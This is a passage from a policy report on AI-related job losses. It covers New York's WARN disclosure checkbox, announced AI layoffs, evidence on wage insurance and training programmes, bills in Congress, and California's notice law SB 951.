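Government records avoid some of the problems of surveys because companies must file them. New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers to notify the state before large layoffs. In March 2025, the state's labour department added a checkbox to the form for employers to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

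No employer ticked the box in the first year. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counts more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that the employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked publicly about adopting AI.

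National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) gives two possible explanations for why no employers cited AI on their WARN forms. AI may not be causing mass layoffs in New York, or employers may not be reporting the layoffs it causes. Companies gave other reasons, including economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation.

Some under-reporting is much more likely than a true zero. The question covers every kind of automation, including warehouse robots and self-service tills, and it asks about layoffs to which technology contributed. If automation played a part at only 2% of employers and all of them reported it, the chance of finding none among 162 employers would be 0.98^162, or about 4%. At 5% of employers, the chance would be about one in 4,000. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that employers are independent of each other, but a count of zero suggests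 that the form misses at least some cases.

Employers can honestly leave the box empty for several reasons. The state added the question without changing the WARN Act, so employers may be unsure whether they have to answer, as the National Law Review points out. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, describe the checkbox as mandatory, so even employment lawyers disagree. The form also doesn't define "automation", so a bank that needs fewer analysts because the remaining ones work faster with AI might attribute the cuts to efficiency.

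Employers also have a motive to leave it empty. Before the form changed, Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that employers' reluctance to admit that technology had caused job cuts could defeat the policy. A company may please investors by saying that AI has made it leaner, but it gains nothing by telling the state that software replaced 200 people, and doing so could bring a dispute with a union or questions from lawmakers.

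The notices also exclude many job losses by design. Gutstein and Uddin explain that a layoff of between 25 and 249 full-time workers counts as a mass layoff only if it affects at least a third of the people at the site. An office of 900 could lay off 240 people in a month without meeting that test. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports a nurses' union's claim that 12 layoffs at the Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx were a direct result of AI. Twelve jobs are too few to count as a mass layoff, so a case of this size would not appear in the record even if AI was the cause and the employer openly said so.

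A company that stops hiring does not have to file a layoff notice. This may be the largest omission from the notices, since UK executives expected most of AI's job cuts to come from slower hiring. *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* (Marken and Malek Ash, 2026) reports that, because of AI, two-thirds of employers now want different things from the people they hire for junior jobs. Graduates who fail to get a first job for that reason are not counted in layoff notices.

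A New York bill that was awaiting the governor's signature in August would fill part of this gap by requiring private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, according to the State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). California and Connecticut have also passed laws on AI and layoff notices.

### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

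Public announcements differ greatly from New York's forms. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). In the same months of 2025, they cited it for 54,694.

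The count has therefore grown to 2.6 times its earlier level in a year, but 142,393 cuts still amount to fewer than one job for every 1,000 of the about 160 million people employed in the US. The cuts also came in bursts. The firm's chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, said AI was "back in a big way" in November after three quiet months, and that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing it.

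Just Capital quotes a spring 2026 estimate by Goldman Sachs researchers that AI was eliminating about 16,000 US jobs a month. Over 11 months that would be 176,000, which is similar to Challenger's 142,393. The two numbers measure different things, so their closeness is only weak support for either. Challenger counts the cuts that employers choose to announce, and a company that announces 1,000 may end up making 600 or 1,500.

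Goldman Sachs has also studied what companies tell their investors. In the third quarter of 2025, managers attributed just over 15% of the layoffs they discussed on earnings calls to AI, and Fortune (2025) reports that the share had risen notably during the year. Companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce also appeared to be cutting hiring more than others. This supports the view that AI affects recruitment before it leads to mass layoffs, though companies with weak sales might both hire less and talk more about AI.

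Between March 2025 and early 2026, companies across the country publicly attributed a substantial number of job cuts to AI, while employers in New York, filling out an official form, attributed none of theirs to automation of any kind. New York has a large share of the country's banks, media companies and other office employers, so one might expect some AI layoffs there.

Unlike the forms, announcements can overstate AI's role in job cuts. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to blame AI, because investors would rather hear about new technology than about a mistake, and this would be a kind of AI-washing. New York's zero is almost certainly too low. Challenger's 21% may be higher than the share of cuts that AI caused, but it may also be lower, because some companies that replace people with AI never mention it. Neither record can show which error is larger, because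 both depend on employers to name the cause.

Regulators investigating AI-washing can demand documents and compare them with the company's claims. In March 2024, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. The firms paid $400,000 in total, without admitting or denying the charges.

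Such cases prove that some companies exaggerate, but they are a poor guide to how many do, because regulators investigate few companies. Securities law also deals with statements that mislead investors or clients about something important to them, so a company that claimed to be preparing its workers for AI and then gave them a ten-minute video would probably never face a case.

### What companies publish about their own programmes

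Just Capital tracks what the 500 largest US employers announce they are doing for workers. Whittaker reports that about 180 of them had publicly described AI-related actions affecting workers since December 2025, and that 161 had announced actions meant to support workers. Those 161 companies are 32% of the 500, which is within the range in the Milken poll, where 21% to 45% of leaders said their companies take part in each of the six policies.

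The agreement is encouraging, but the measures differ. Just Capital counted any supportive action, so a company could qualify with a training course unrelated to the six policies. Many companies may train their staff without announcing it, which would help explain why 32% is less than half of the 68% of leaders surveyed by Just Capital who reported AI training. Companies that employ many people in shops and other frontline jobs were among the most likely to have announced an action. Six of the 20 industries Just Capital examined had a higher share of companies taking action than the technology industry did, although the technology companies that acted took about twice as many actions each.

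Whittaker's most detailed example is ServiceNow, a business software company. It uses AI agents on its internal IT service desk, where they now resolve 90% of requests. The company assessed the service desk staff's skills, trained them and discussed their careers with them individually. Then 85% moved to new roles, in areas such as security and AI operations, and the other 15% now supervise the AI agents.

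If the account is accurate, ServiceNow automated most of a team's work without laying anyone off, which shows that layoffs are a choice even when AI takes over nearly all of a job. ServiceNow was unusually well placed to make that choice. It sells AI software, so it could use technically skilled staff elsewhere and has a commercial interest in automation turning out well for workers. The account doesn't cover future hiring. If the new roles would otherwise have gone to outside applicants, the AI agents still reduced the number of jobs available to people outside the company.

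The other examples are harder to judge. General Dynamics Information Technology, a government contractor, has moved 12,000 employees into new roles since 2023, and more than 9,000 have earned certificates in AI, cybersecurity and other technologies. Large companies routinely move people, so the first number is hard to interpret without a comparison with the years before AI. Kimberly-Clark, which makes tissues and nappies, reports that employees who complete its digital training improve their skills by an average of 60%. That average excludes employees who dropped out, who may have learned least.

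The Milken pollsters' own examples need the same kind of detail. Walmart's commitment to train all its employees is only a plan, and the number who finish a course and use what they learned would be better evidence. IBM's promise to triple entry-level hiring could mean a few hundred jobs or many thousands, depending on how many people it hired before. For IKEA, readers need to know what share of the affected customer service workers became design advisers and what happened to the rest. Meta's recording of its employees' work coincided with layoffs, but the timing alone does not show that AI trained on those recordings will replace anyone. To show that, someone would have to compare the recorded tasks with the jobs Meta later cut.

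## Trials and evaluations of the policies in the poll

Researchers have tested wage insurance and training on tens of thousands of workers, some of them in randomised trials. These workers entered the studies before companies used generative AI, so a programme that helped them may not help people whose jobs AI eliminates.

### Wage insurance

If a worker loses a $60,000 job and finds one that pays $45,000, wage insurance that covers half the loss for two years pays $7,500 a year, or $15,000 in all. The worker's income is $52,500 for those two years and then falls to $45,000, unless the new job's pay has risen by then.

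The payment also affects how people look for work. It makes a $45,000 offer worth $52,500, so the worker has more reason to search and to accept. But it weakens the incentive to hold out for a higher salary. A $50,000 job would come with a payment of only $5,000, so the extra $5,000 in salary would raise the worker's income by $2,500 while the payments last. So in theory, wage insurance could shorten unemployment, lead people to take worse jobs, or both.

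The US ran a scheme of this kind under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. TAA normally offered training and extended unemployment benefits. From 2009, workers aged 50 or over could instead take a new job and receive half of any loss in pay for up to two years. The scheme paid at most $10,000 in total, so the worker in the example would reach the limit after 16 months and recover a third of the two-year loss. It also excluded anyone earning more than $50,000 in the new job, such as someone whose pay fell from $90,000 to $60,000.

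*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the age limit to measure the scheme's effect, comparing workers just over 50, who qualified, with similar workers slightly too young to qualify. It linked layoffs at about 1,000 firms to the earnings records of 76,500 workers. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which could reduce employment at that age, so the paper subtracted the change at age 50 among workers from firms whose TAA applications the government had refused.

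Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 (26%) more than they otherwise would have, not counting the insurance payments.

Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers spent about 16 fewer weeks out of work over the four years. The study's figures imply that they had earned roughly $45,000 a year before the layoff, so 16 weeks at their old pay would account for about $14,000 of the $18,000. The study found no sign that people took worse jobs. It also found no increase in moves to other industries, although supporters of wage insurance had hoped for one.

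Workers just too young for the scheme earned an average of $68,630 over the four years, less than two-fifths of their former pay. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), the researchers' summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the workers in the sample as older and less educated than most displaced workers, with more years in their previous jobs. People in this position had a lot to gain from getting back to work quickly.

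The researchers estimate that higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits more than covered the scheme's cost. Payments averaged about $5,600 per recipient, and many eligible workers received nothing because they found no job or took no pay cut. However, the alternative was unusually expensive because TAA could pay for training and extended benefits for up to three years. Simulations by Hyman and colleagues suggest that the effect on employment does not depend on that alternative, but the savings to the government might.

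### The Canadian trial

Canada got much weaker results from the Earnings Supplement Project, a randomised trial in the mid-1990s. According to *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer 2010), the project enrolled 8,144 unemployed people and offered half of them, chosen at random, 75% of any loss in pay, up to $250 a week. To qualify, they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and payments ended two years after the offer.

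Offering the supplement raised the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But 15 months after the start, the group offered it was earning 4.6% less on average than the control group, and the time people spent on unemployment benefits had hardly changed. The project cost the government $1,340 per person offered the supplement over those 15 months.

The 26-week deadline probably explains much of the difference from the US result. Six in ten people in the Canadian trial did not find a job in time to qualify, and only two in ten received a payment. An earlier pilot of the US scheme had the same deadline, and few workers received payments until the government removed the deadline. The Canadian trial has the stronger design because it assigned the offer at random, but it tested a version that most people could not use.

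It also gives some support to the worry about worse jobs. In focus groups, workers said the supplement made them consider lower-paid work but did not make them search harder. Voyer concludes that such a scheme is better at compensating people for lost pay than at getting them back to work.

In Germany, researchers told eligible workers about a wage insurance scheme for people aged 50 or over. Hyman and colleagues report that awareness rose but take-up barely increased. One possible reason is that workers had to apply before starting their new job.

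### Wage insurance for workers displaced by AI

The US results apply best to older workers who lose a long-held job and can find only lower-paid work. The effects did not differ detectably by education or local unemployment rate, which makes it more plausible that they also apply to office workers.

The results apply least well to people at the start of their careers. Palagashvili told a US Senate committee that the clearest evidence of potential concern about AI and jobs was among younger workers entering highly exposed occupations. Wage insurance can't help graduates who never get a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes federal wage insurance for workers over a certain age who have to take lower-paid jobs because of AI. The age limit, which the US scheme also has, would exclude graduates.

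It would also require someone to decide which job losses AI had caused. TAA investigators faced a similar problem with trade. They could subpoena company records but needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of imports from those of automation. They approved about 61% of petitions. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) expect AI's effects to be especially hard to isolate because AI affects the whole economy. They also question whether it is fair to help people who lose jobs to AI but not those who lose jobs to other technologies. One compromise they suggest is to cover job losses with large structural causes, using evidence such as mass layoffs or a shrinking occupation.

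A scheme that broad could lower wage offers. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for the TAA scheme, and employers did not know who they were. Liberty Street Economics warns that employers might offer less if most applicants had wage insurance. An employer that cut a $45,000 offer by $2,000 would cost the worker in the example only $1,000 a year, because the insurance would pay the other $1,000. In a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs, Tawil recommends piloting wage insurance. A pilot could check for this effect by covering every laid-off worker in some regions and comparing wage offers there with those elsewhere.

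### Federal training and help with job search

Workers in training give up pay now in return for higher pay later. Someone who could earn $3,000 a month and trains full time for five months gives up $15,000. If the course then raises their pay by $250 a month, they need five years to recover the loss, even if the course is free.

The largest test of federal training is a randomised evaluation of two national programmes, one for adults and one for "dislocated workers", mostly people who have been laid off and are unlikely to return to their old occupation. Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports the results after 30 months. The researchers chose 28 local areas at random, and staff there enrolled more than 35,000 jobseekers, most of them in 2012. One group could use only the basic services open to everyone. A second group could also get help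 from staff, such as career advice and skills assessments. A third group could get all of this and also apply for funded training.

Access to funded training did not significantly raise earnings or employment over the 30 months. But this was a weak test of training itself, because many people without access paid for courses themselves or found other funding. 50% of the group with access enrolled in training, compared with 41% of the group that could get staff help but no funded training. If training had raised each trainee's pay by $3,000 a year, average pay in the two groups would have differed by only about $270, which is hard to detect. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

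Among people with access to funding who trained for a specific occupation, only 41% found a job in it, which suggests a problem with the courses.

Staff help did better. According to the survey, people who could get it earned $7,100 (20%) more over 30 months than those who could get only basic services. Official employment records show a gain of $3,300 (7%) over 36 months. The records leave out some work, including self-employment, but they cover everyone in the study and do not depend on memory, so the smaller figure is probably more reliable. Even that gain is surprising, because the group received an average of only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help. They also attended more workshops and earned more credentials, and good advice about which course to take may have had a large effect even if it was brief.

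These results combine the two programmes, but *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?*, by Andersson, Holzer and colleagues, reports them separately. It compared trainees with similar people in two states, without random assignment, and found moderate gains in employment and earnings for adults but none for dislocated workers, the group most like people displaced by AI. A likely reason is that laid-off workers often earned good pay for skills built up over many years, which a short course cannot replace.

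The record of TAA training is more encouraging. Dynan and colleagues cite a study by Benjamin Hyman which found that TAA's training and other support raised workers' earnings over the following decade, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of Virginia data, suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects.

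By contrast, Equitable Growth (2026), a research organisation, describes past US efforts to help workers adjust to trade and globalisation as largely unsuccessful. TAA may have helped the people who used it while reaching too few workers. It spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each but less than $1 billion a year.

### Sector-based training

Some training programmes start with the jobs local employers need to fill. Their staff choose an industry with well-paid vacancies, such as health care or IT, and screen applicants for basic skills and motivation. They then teach technical and workplace skills, help trainees find jobs in that industry, and often stay in touch with them and their employers afterwards.

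*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations of eight sectoral programmes, with 6,465 participants in total. In the year after training, people with access to a programme earned 14% to 38% more than the control groups. Three of the evaluations followed people for five to eleven years, and the gains in the latest year were still 12% to 34%. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than from more people finding work.

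Per Scholas, an IT training provider in New York, took part in two of the evaluations. It raised second-year earnings by 35% for people who joined around 2004 and by 26% for people who joined around 2012, so the first result was probably not due to chance. But St. Nick's Alliance, another New York provider, followed the same model in the later evaluation and had little effect on earnings, so governments that copy the model may not get the same results as Per Scholas.

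The researchers assigned places at random only among people who had passed the screening, so screening did not bias these comparisons, but it does limit whom the results apply to. The participants were mostly people on low incomes without a college degree, and they probably had more motivation and better reading and maths than others with similar incomes and education. A 20% gain for someone earning $20,000 is $4,000, whereas the worker in the wage insurance example would need a 33% rise, or $15,000, to get from $45,000 back to $60,000.

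AI could also reduce the number of jobs these programmes prepare people for. Per Scholas trains people for IT jobs, and Year Up, which had some of the largest gains, places young adults in entry-level IT and business roles. A sector-based programme has an advantage over a fixed list of courses because it can move to another industry when vacancies become scarce. However, its past success in IT would be a poor predictor of its results in the new industry.

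*Workforce Development in the United States* (Holzer, 2026) reviewed the wider research on training and concluded that returns vary considerably between programmes and groups. Dynan and colleagues favour programmes closely tied to employers' needs and short enough for workers to retrain again. The Per Scholas course, which lasts about 15 weeks, fits that description.

*A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, says that retraining and job matching may fail to produce full employment if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy. Past trials of training programmes cannot rule this out, because both the trainees and the control groups looked for work in an economy that still needed human labour.

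### Free community college

Tennessee's legislature created Tennessee Reconnect in 2017 to offer adults free community college. People aged 23 or over can earn a certificate or an associate degree, usually a two-year qualification, without paying tuition or mandatory fees. The state pays only what remains after other scholarships and grants (Tennessee Comptroller's Office, *Comptroller Review Finds Tennessee Reconnect Enrollment Declining, but Participants See Positive Outcomes*, 2026). A poor student whose federal grant already covers tuition therefore gains little or nothing.

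Tuition is also a small part of the cost of studying. ThinkTennessee's *Let's Get to Work* (2025) puts the yearly cost for a student living independently at a technical college in Elizabethton at $23,731, including $4,119 (17%) for tuition and fees and $14,878 for living expenses. If tuition and fees were free, the student would still need $19,612. That helps explain why most Gen X workers in the Milken survey said they would need a guaranteed income while they retrained.

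Veach (2026), in *Tennessee Reconnect Grant Evaluation*, found that Reconnect students were more likely than similar students to earn an associate degree and to earn degrees that the state classes as workforce-ready or high-need. This is useful evidence but weaker than a randomised trial, because adults who seek out a grant may be more determined to finish than the students they are compared with.

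State agencies have given different accounts of enrolment. The Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *New Data Show More Tennesseans Enrolling, Completing, and Advancing Through Tennessee Reconnect* (2025) announced that enrolment was rising and that participants were seeing higher wages. Six months later, the Tennessee Comptroller's Office reported that enrolment was declining. The agencies may have looked at different years or counted different students, but the commission runs the programme and has more reason to present it favourably. The higher wages may also not be a result of free tuition, since pay tends to rise with age and experience.

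The Milken Institute has since published its own research paper, *New Pathways*, in which Smith examines a national "Second Chance" programme that would help adults earn certificates and associate degrees at public community colleges. Smith draws on existing research, data on college costs and enrolment, and lessons from Tennessee and Michigan, so the case for the programme depends on the quality of that earlier evidence.

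Some of the best evidence concerns particular courses. Katz and colleagues cite a study of community colleges that used lotteries to fill oversubscribed vocational courses in fields such as nursing. People who won a place earned much more as a result. Project Quest in San Antonio, one of the eight sector-based programmes, also raised earnings in the long term. It sends people to community college for health care courses lasting one to three years and supports them throughout. Offering free places on any course, without that support, may do much less.

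Unemployed workers also tend to be older and more experienced than other community college students. They give up more pay to study and have fewer working years in which to earn it back, so results for students in general may overstate the benefit to them.

According to the Milken Institute transcript, Donald Howard of the Irvine Foundation told the conference panel that California's community colleges, nonprofits and public workforce programmes had not done well at training people for the jobs that would be available. He added that, by some estimates, the training system will need four times its current funding.

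### Advance notice

Advance notice of a layoff lets workers look for a new job while still being paid. Someone on $60,000 who needs 20 weeks to find work loses about $23,000 in pay if the search starts on the day of the layoff. With 60 days' notice and an equally effective search, that person is unpaid for about 11 weeks and loses about $13,000. If searching while working full-time is only half as effective, notice saves about $5,000 instead of $10,000.

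The TAA results give some indirect support for this reasoning, since most of the gain from wage insurance came from people spending less time out of work. But wage insurance also gave them a financial reason to accept lower-paid jobs, which notice does not. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay when their benefits are about to run out. If workers treat the end of a job similarly, many would do most of their searching in the last few weeks, so doubling the notice period would not double the benefit.

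The effect of advance notice is hard to measure by comparing laid-off workers who had it with those who did not. Companies that warn their staff may also offer better severance pay or help finding work. Some workers also find a job during the notice period and leave early, so a survey of laid-off people would miss those whom notice helped most. A fairer test would compare workers at companies just above and just below 100 employees, the usual threshold in the federal law, and include everyone employed when their company decided on the cuts.

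The benefit also depends on whether employers comply. No federal agency enforces the notice law, so workers, unions or local governments have to sue. An employer that gives no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, but a worker who needs a reference may not want to sue.

With AI, layoff notice is most useful when a company replaces a whole team at once. It doesn't help people whom companies never hire. Requiring notice only for AI-related cuts would also depend on employers admitting the cause, and no New York employer did so in the first year of the state's checkbox. Requiring notice for all large layoffs avoids that problem. Voyer also suggests work-sharing, in which a company cuts everyone's hours instead of laying some people off. This can prevent some layoffs and warn staff that others may follow.

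### Tax incentives

A tax credit for training lowers the employer's cost, but the government also pays for training that would have happened without it. For example, a company that already trains 100 workers a year at $2,000 each might train 110 if the government introduced a 20% credit, worth $400 per worker. The credit would cost $44,000 and add ten trained workers, or $4,400 for each extra one, which is more than twice the price of the course. The company would have to train at least 125 workers to bring that cost down to $2,000.

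A credit that covered only increases in training would waste less money. But it would penalise companies that already train a lot, and a company could cut its training one year and claim the credit for restoring it the next.

Wage supplements have a similar weakness, which Voyer calls deadweight. The government pays some people to do what they would have done anyway. Larger payments lead more people to act but also give more money to those who would have acted anyway, and governments cannot tell the two groups apart in advance.

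Katz and colleagues think that transferable skills with a recognised certificate played a key role in the earnings gains in the sector-based trials. They also think employers probably provide too little training in such skills because other firms can poach the workers. A tax credit limited to recognised certificates would therefore be more likely to pay for training that companies would not otherwise provide than a credit for courses on a firm's own software. But the trials tested programmes run mostly by community organisations, and an employer with a tax credit may not screen, support or place people in the same way.

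Another argument for tax incentives does not depend on poaching. Kornbluh and Rodney cite research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that the US tax system burdens labour more than capital and so encourages companies to replace workers with machines. Dynan and colleagues report an official estimate that new equipment investments that just cover their cost of funding will be taxed at only about 6% in the coming decade. A training credit could offset part of this advantage, but so could a change in how the government taxes equipment.

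Training incentives for employers have a more basic limit because a displaced worker has no employer to claim the credit. A company could receive it for training the staff it keeps while laying off others. A credit for hiring displaced workers would reach them more directly. Hyman and colleagues report that wage insurance had larger and faster effects on employment than the average employer subsidy in an earlier review of labour market programmes, although the studies covered different people and places.

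### Portable benefits

A portable benefit belongs to the worker rather than the job. In one common design, every employer pays, in proportion to pay or hours, into an account in the worker's name. Someone with two half-time jobs would get a half-size contribution from each employer instead of failing to qualify at either.

Some US benefits already work this way. Social Security credits follow people from job to job, and workers can usually move their retirement savings to a new plan. But under some plans, workers who leave within three years lose all of the employer's contributions. If the employer contributes 4% of a $60,000 salary under such a plan, a worker who resigns after two years loses $4,800.

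Health insurance is harder to carry over. US law generally lets people stay on a former employer's plan for up to 18 months, but they usually have to pay the full premium, including the share the employer used to pay, which someone who has just lost their income may not be able to afford. Leadership Now Project's *Business Plan for America* calls for a framework that would let workers keep health insurance, retirement savings and other benefits across jobs. This would help displaced workers much more if someone else paid the premiums between jobs.

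Portable benefits could reduce gaps in coverage, make people more willing to change jobs, or both. A pilot that reports only how many people opened accounts would not measure either effect. Researchers would also need to track wages, because employers could fund the contributions by giving smaller raises. The benefits would be most relevant to AI if displaced workers moved into contract or gig work, which often comes without employer benefits, but they would not help anyone find that work.

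### AI workforce impact assessments

If impact assessments were required, a company would have to study a planned use of AI before introducing it. Managers would list the tasks the system will take over and who does them now, estimate the effect on jobs and pay, and describe any retraining plans. The law could then require them to share the results with staff or a regulator.

The study protects people only if managers change their plans, a union uses it in bargaining, or workers and colleges use the warning to prepare. Environmental assessments in the US have the same limit, since federal law requires agencies to study a project's effects but does not stop them from approving a harmful one.

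The estimates may also be wrong. Palagashvili warns against equating automated tasks with lost jobs. If AI takes over 40% of the work of five insurance clerks, the company could cut two jobs or keep all five clerks and handle more claims. McKinsey's surveys of expected and actual job cuts showed that executives have struggled with such forecasts even for their own organisations. Employers may also favour optimistic estimates if a pessimistic one would bring a dispute or an inspection.

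A government could test the idea in its own departments by requiring half of them, chosen at random, to complete assessments before introducing AI. After a few years, it could compare layoffs, retraining and delays in the two halves. The number of completed assessments would show only whether departments had followed the rule.

### Strength of evidence and popularity

The table compares the main results for wage insurance, training and free college.

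| Programme | Type of test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| US wage insurance for workers aged 50 or over | Comparison around an age limit | Earnings 26% higher over four years |
| Canadian Earnings Supplement Project | Randomised trial | Full-time work up 4.4 points within six months, but earnings 4.6% lower at 15 months |
| Federally funded training | Randomised trial | No significant gain in earnings over 30 months |
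| Federal staff help with job search | Randomised trial | Earnings 7% higher over 36 months in official records |
| Sector-based training | Four randomised evaluations | Earnings 12% to 34% higher in the latest year of the longer studies |
| Free college for adults in Tennessee | Comparison with similar students | More likely to earn an associate degree |

Wage insurance has the strongest evidence for older displaced workers, provided they have enough time to find a job and qualify. Sector-based training has the strongest evidence overall, but that evidence comes from people on low incomes who passed a screening process. The evidence that free tuition alone raises earnings is weaker. None of these studies tested advance notice, tax incentives, portable benefits or impact assessments, so they can't be used to rank those four.

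The published accounts of the poll give no separate figures for the six policies, so the policies can't be ranked by popularity. The Milken Institute-Harris Poll press release highlights community college but does not mention wage insurance, although the evidence for wage insurance's effect on earnings is better than the evidence for free tuition.

The poll measured support for policies by name, but versions of the same policy can have very different results. "Government-funded community college" could mean a nursing course with a support worker and links to local hospitals, or a free place on any course the college offers. The trials support funding the nursing course much more strongly than funding free places on any course.

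## What governments have done about AI and jobs

In May 2026, Kornbluh and Rodney argued in Fortune that business and the public had reached the same conclusion about AI and jobs, and that "Washington has not caught up". Congress has passed no major law to help workers displaced by AI, though some bills have sponsors from both parties and several states have passed laws. Business groups have fought one of the measures that business leaders supported in the Harris poll.

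### Bills in Congress

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, counted six bills on the subject in the year to mid-March 2026. They mainly aimed to measure AI's effects on jobs and to support training. Members of Congress have introduced larger proposals since then. The table includes eight bills related to the policies in the poll.

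| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Companies report AI-related layoffs and hiring every quarter |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Banks (R), Hickenlooper (D) | The Labor Department collects more data on AI and jobs |
| AI Workforce Training Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Employers get a tax credit for AI training |
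| Digital Skills for Today's Workforce Act | Vindman (D), Valadao (R) | Grants pay for teaching AI and digital skills |
| Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act | Warnock (D), Durbin (D) | Grants pay for training workers displaced by automation |
| Unlocking Benefits for Independent Workers Act | Cassidy (R) | Companies can offer contractors portable benefits with less legal risk |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Kelly (D) | The AI industry pays for training and a stronger safety net |
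| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Wyden (D) | More people get unemployment benefits, and for longer in a downturn |

The four bills led by both parties would collect data or subsidise training. None would create wage insurance, make community college free or require AI workforce impact assessments. The two most ambitious proposals, Kelly's and Wyden's, come from Democrats. *AI and the Workforce* (2026), by the business group Leadership Now Project, lists seven bills as bipartisan but names sponsors from only one party for three of them.

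Congress had apparently passed none of the eight bills by early December 2026. Any that it has not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would make listed companies and federal agencies report each quarter how many workers they laid off, hired and are retraining because of AI, and how many positions they left unfilled because of it. The Labor Department would decide which unlisted companies must report too. The number of unfilled positions would show some of the slower hiring that doesn't appear in layoff notices. The retraining figures would also help researchers test the say-do gap by comparing executives' claims with the number of people their companies retrain.

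The bill would not give workers advance notice of layoffs. A company that laid people off on 2 January would have until 30 April to report it, and the department would publish the figures by the end of May. The bill sets no penalty for failing to report. It also relies on employers to judge which cuts are "substantially due" to AI, and GovAI questions whether anyone can do this reliably.

*Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, 2026) announced a House version in June. The bill's only Republican co-lead, James Moylan, cannot vote on its final passage because he is the delegate from Guam.

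The PREPARE Act has broader Republican support, with three Republican and two Democratic senators backing it. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), it would set up a research hub in the Labor Department, add questions about AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to share data voluntarily. Employers would also have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, as New York already asks them to.

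The bipartisan bills most closely match the poll's tax incentives option. The AI Workforce Training Act would give employers a tax credit for 30% of their spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. This could lead some employers to offer training they otherwise wouldn't. In the earlier example, a $2,000 course brings the company an average of $1,500 because half the trained workers leave. The credit would cut the cost to $1,400, so the company would gain $100 instead of losing $500. But employers would also claim the credit for training they already provide.

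Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that under Wyden's bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks under the current standard. The bill would also set national minimum standards for benefits, which now vary greatly between states.

### Federal measures already in force

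The largest recent federal step on training, though not designed for AI, is a tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025. From July 2026, it extends Pell Grants, the main federal aid for low-income students, to job-training courses of between 8 and 15 weeks. Many community colleges teach such courses, so this is a limited version of one of the six policies. Members of both parties had supported grants for short courses, but the law included many other measures and passed with no Democratic votes.

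In August 2025, the Labor Department encouraged states to spend federal training money on AI skills but provided no new money. Kornbluh and Rodney themselves praise the administration's effort to extend retirement tax credits to self-employed people, which resembles a portable benefit. "Washington has not caught up" fairly describes laws on AI displacement, but it leaves out these smaller measures.

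### California's notice law

California's SB 951 is a good test of whether businesses that support advance notice will also support a law requiring it. Democratic state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes wrote the bill, and the state's union federation sponsored it. The table shows the spring version, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins described it, the June version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026).

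| | Spring 2026 | June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI-driven layoffs | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days, already the rule for all mass layoffs |
| Smallest layoff covered | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 workers | 50 workers, already the rule |
| Right to bid first for other jobs with the employer | Yes | Yes, if the employer has more than 100 workers | No |
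| When AI leads an employer to stop hiring for a job | Employer notifies workers and local bodies | Employer notifies the state | State studies the subject by January 2028 |

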